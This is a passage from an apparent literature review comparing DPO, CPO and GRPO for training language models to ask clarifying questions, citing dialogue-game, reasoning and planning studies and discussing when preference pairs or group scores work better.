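DPO and CPO also had difficulty recovering varied behaviour from a pretrained model. One possible reason is that, when two questions earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. For example, if asking about the rail and asking about the price work equally well, but the reference model asks about the rail 99 times as often, the best policy does too. The same is true of GRPO with the same penalty, so the difficulty may come as much from the starting model as from preference pairs.

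Finally, the imitation loss made GRPO more robust in some of the multi-turn settings. It keeps training the policy on examples of good behaviour even when none of the sampled attempts contain any. This could help the shopping policy that stopped asking a second question, because it would keep training on conversations with two questions, but nobody has tested the loss on that task. Khebour and Krishnaswamy had already included a penalty for moving away from the imitation model, with a weight of 0.04, and it didn't prevent the failure.

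### Comparisons in games, reasoning and planning

Dialogue games resemble clarification more closely because one player often has to get information from another. *Playpen* (2025) compares SFT, two forms of DPO, and GRPO for training models on games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word and the other guesses it. Only GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar games without harming other skills.

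The two methods differed in their training data as well as their loss. DPO used recorded games, with successful games as the chosen examples and failed or abandoned ones as the rejected examples. One version used about 10,000 pairs of whole dialogues, and the other used about 86,000 pairs of single turns. GRPO used games that the policy played during training. The experiment therefore cannot show whether GRPO's advantage over DPO came from live practice, group scores, or both.

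*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) narrows the difference in data by sampling new answers for DPO too. Its DPO baseline ran for four rounds of about 3,000 prompts, and the GRPO baseline used the same pool of prompts. The paper matches the training budget between DPO and Step-DPO, a version that compares individual reasoning steps, but reports no such match for GRPO. It found GRPO less efficient than its own method and too computationally demanding to apply to larger models with long reasoning. The tasks involve no conversation, so the results are evidence about efficiency but not about asking questions.

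Training time can also depend on how long it takes to score one attempt. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to train a language model that writes plans for a game-playing agent. The agent, a second model, carries out each plan repeatedly to score it, because chance strongly affects any single run. In the evaluation, the agent ran 10 plans with 50 random seeds.

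Recorded pairs suit this arrangement because the planner can learn from scores gathered in one large batch. Standard GRPO would need new plans and new agent runs after each update. Averaging over many runs also makes the labels depend less on luck. Volovikova and colleagues describe DPO as a light bias towards better plans that does not assign precise credit to the steps within them. This may be enough to choose among whole plans but not to tell which of several questions was useful.

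### When each family has the advantage

Preference pairs have their clearest advantage when a policy seldom asks the questions the developer wants, because the pairs can supply those questions. Pairs are also useful when a judge can identify which of two conversations is better but can't score them reliably, or when each score takes a long time to obtain. In the diagram experiment, DPO needed about half the training time of offline GRPO and a sixth that of online GRPO.

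Group scores have the advantage when a task already has several scored attempts. They also use the attempts between the best and the worst, and they average out some of the luck in the scores. The diagram experiment suggests that this can help even without live sampling. The advantage should shrink if DPO gets more of the possible pairs, or if each label reflects an average over many conversations.

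Live sampling is more useful when a question pays off several turns later, and both families can use it, as ACT does with pairs.

The choice of method often makes little difference, as in SpeakRL's booking tasks and CollabLLM's comparison of DPO with PPO. When both methods have good examples and a reward that measures the right thing, finding out which is better requires a closely matched comparison and several runs.
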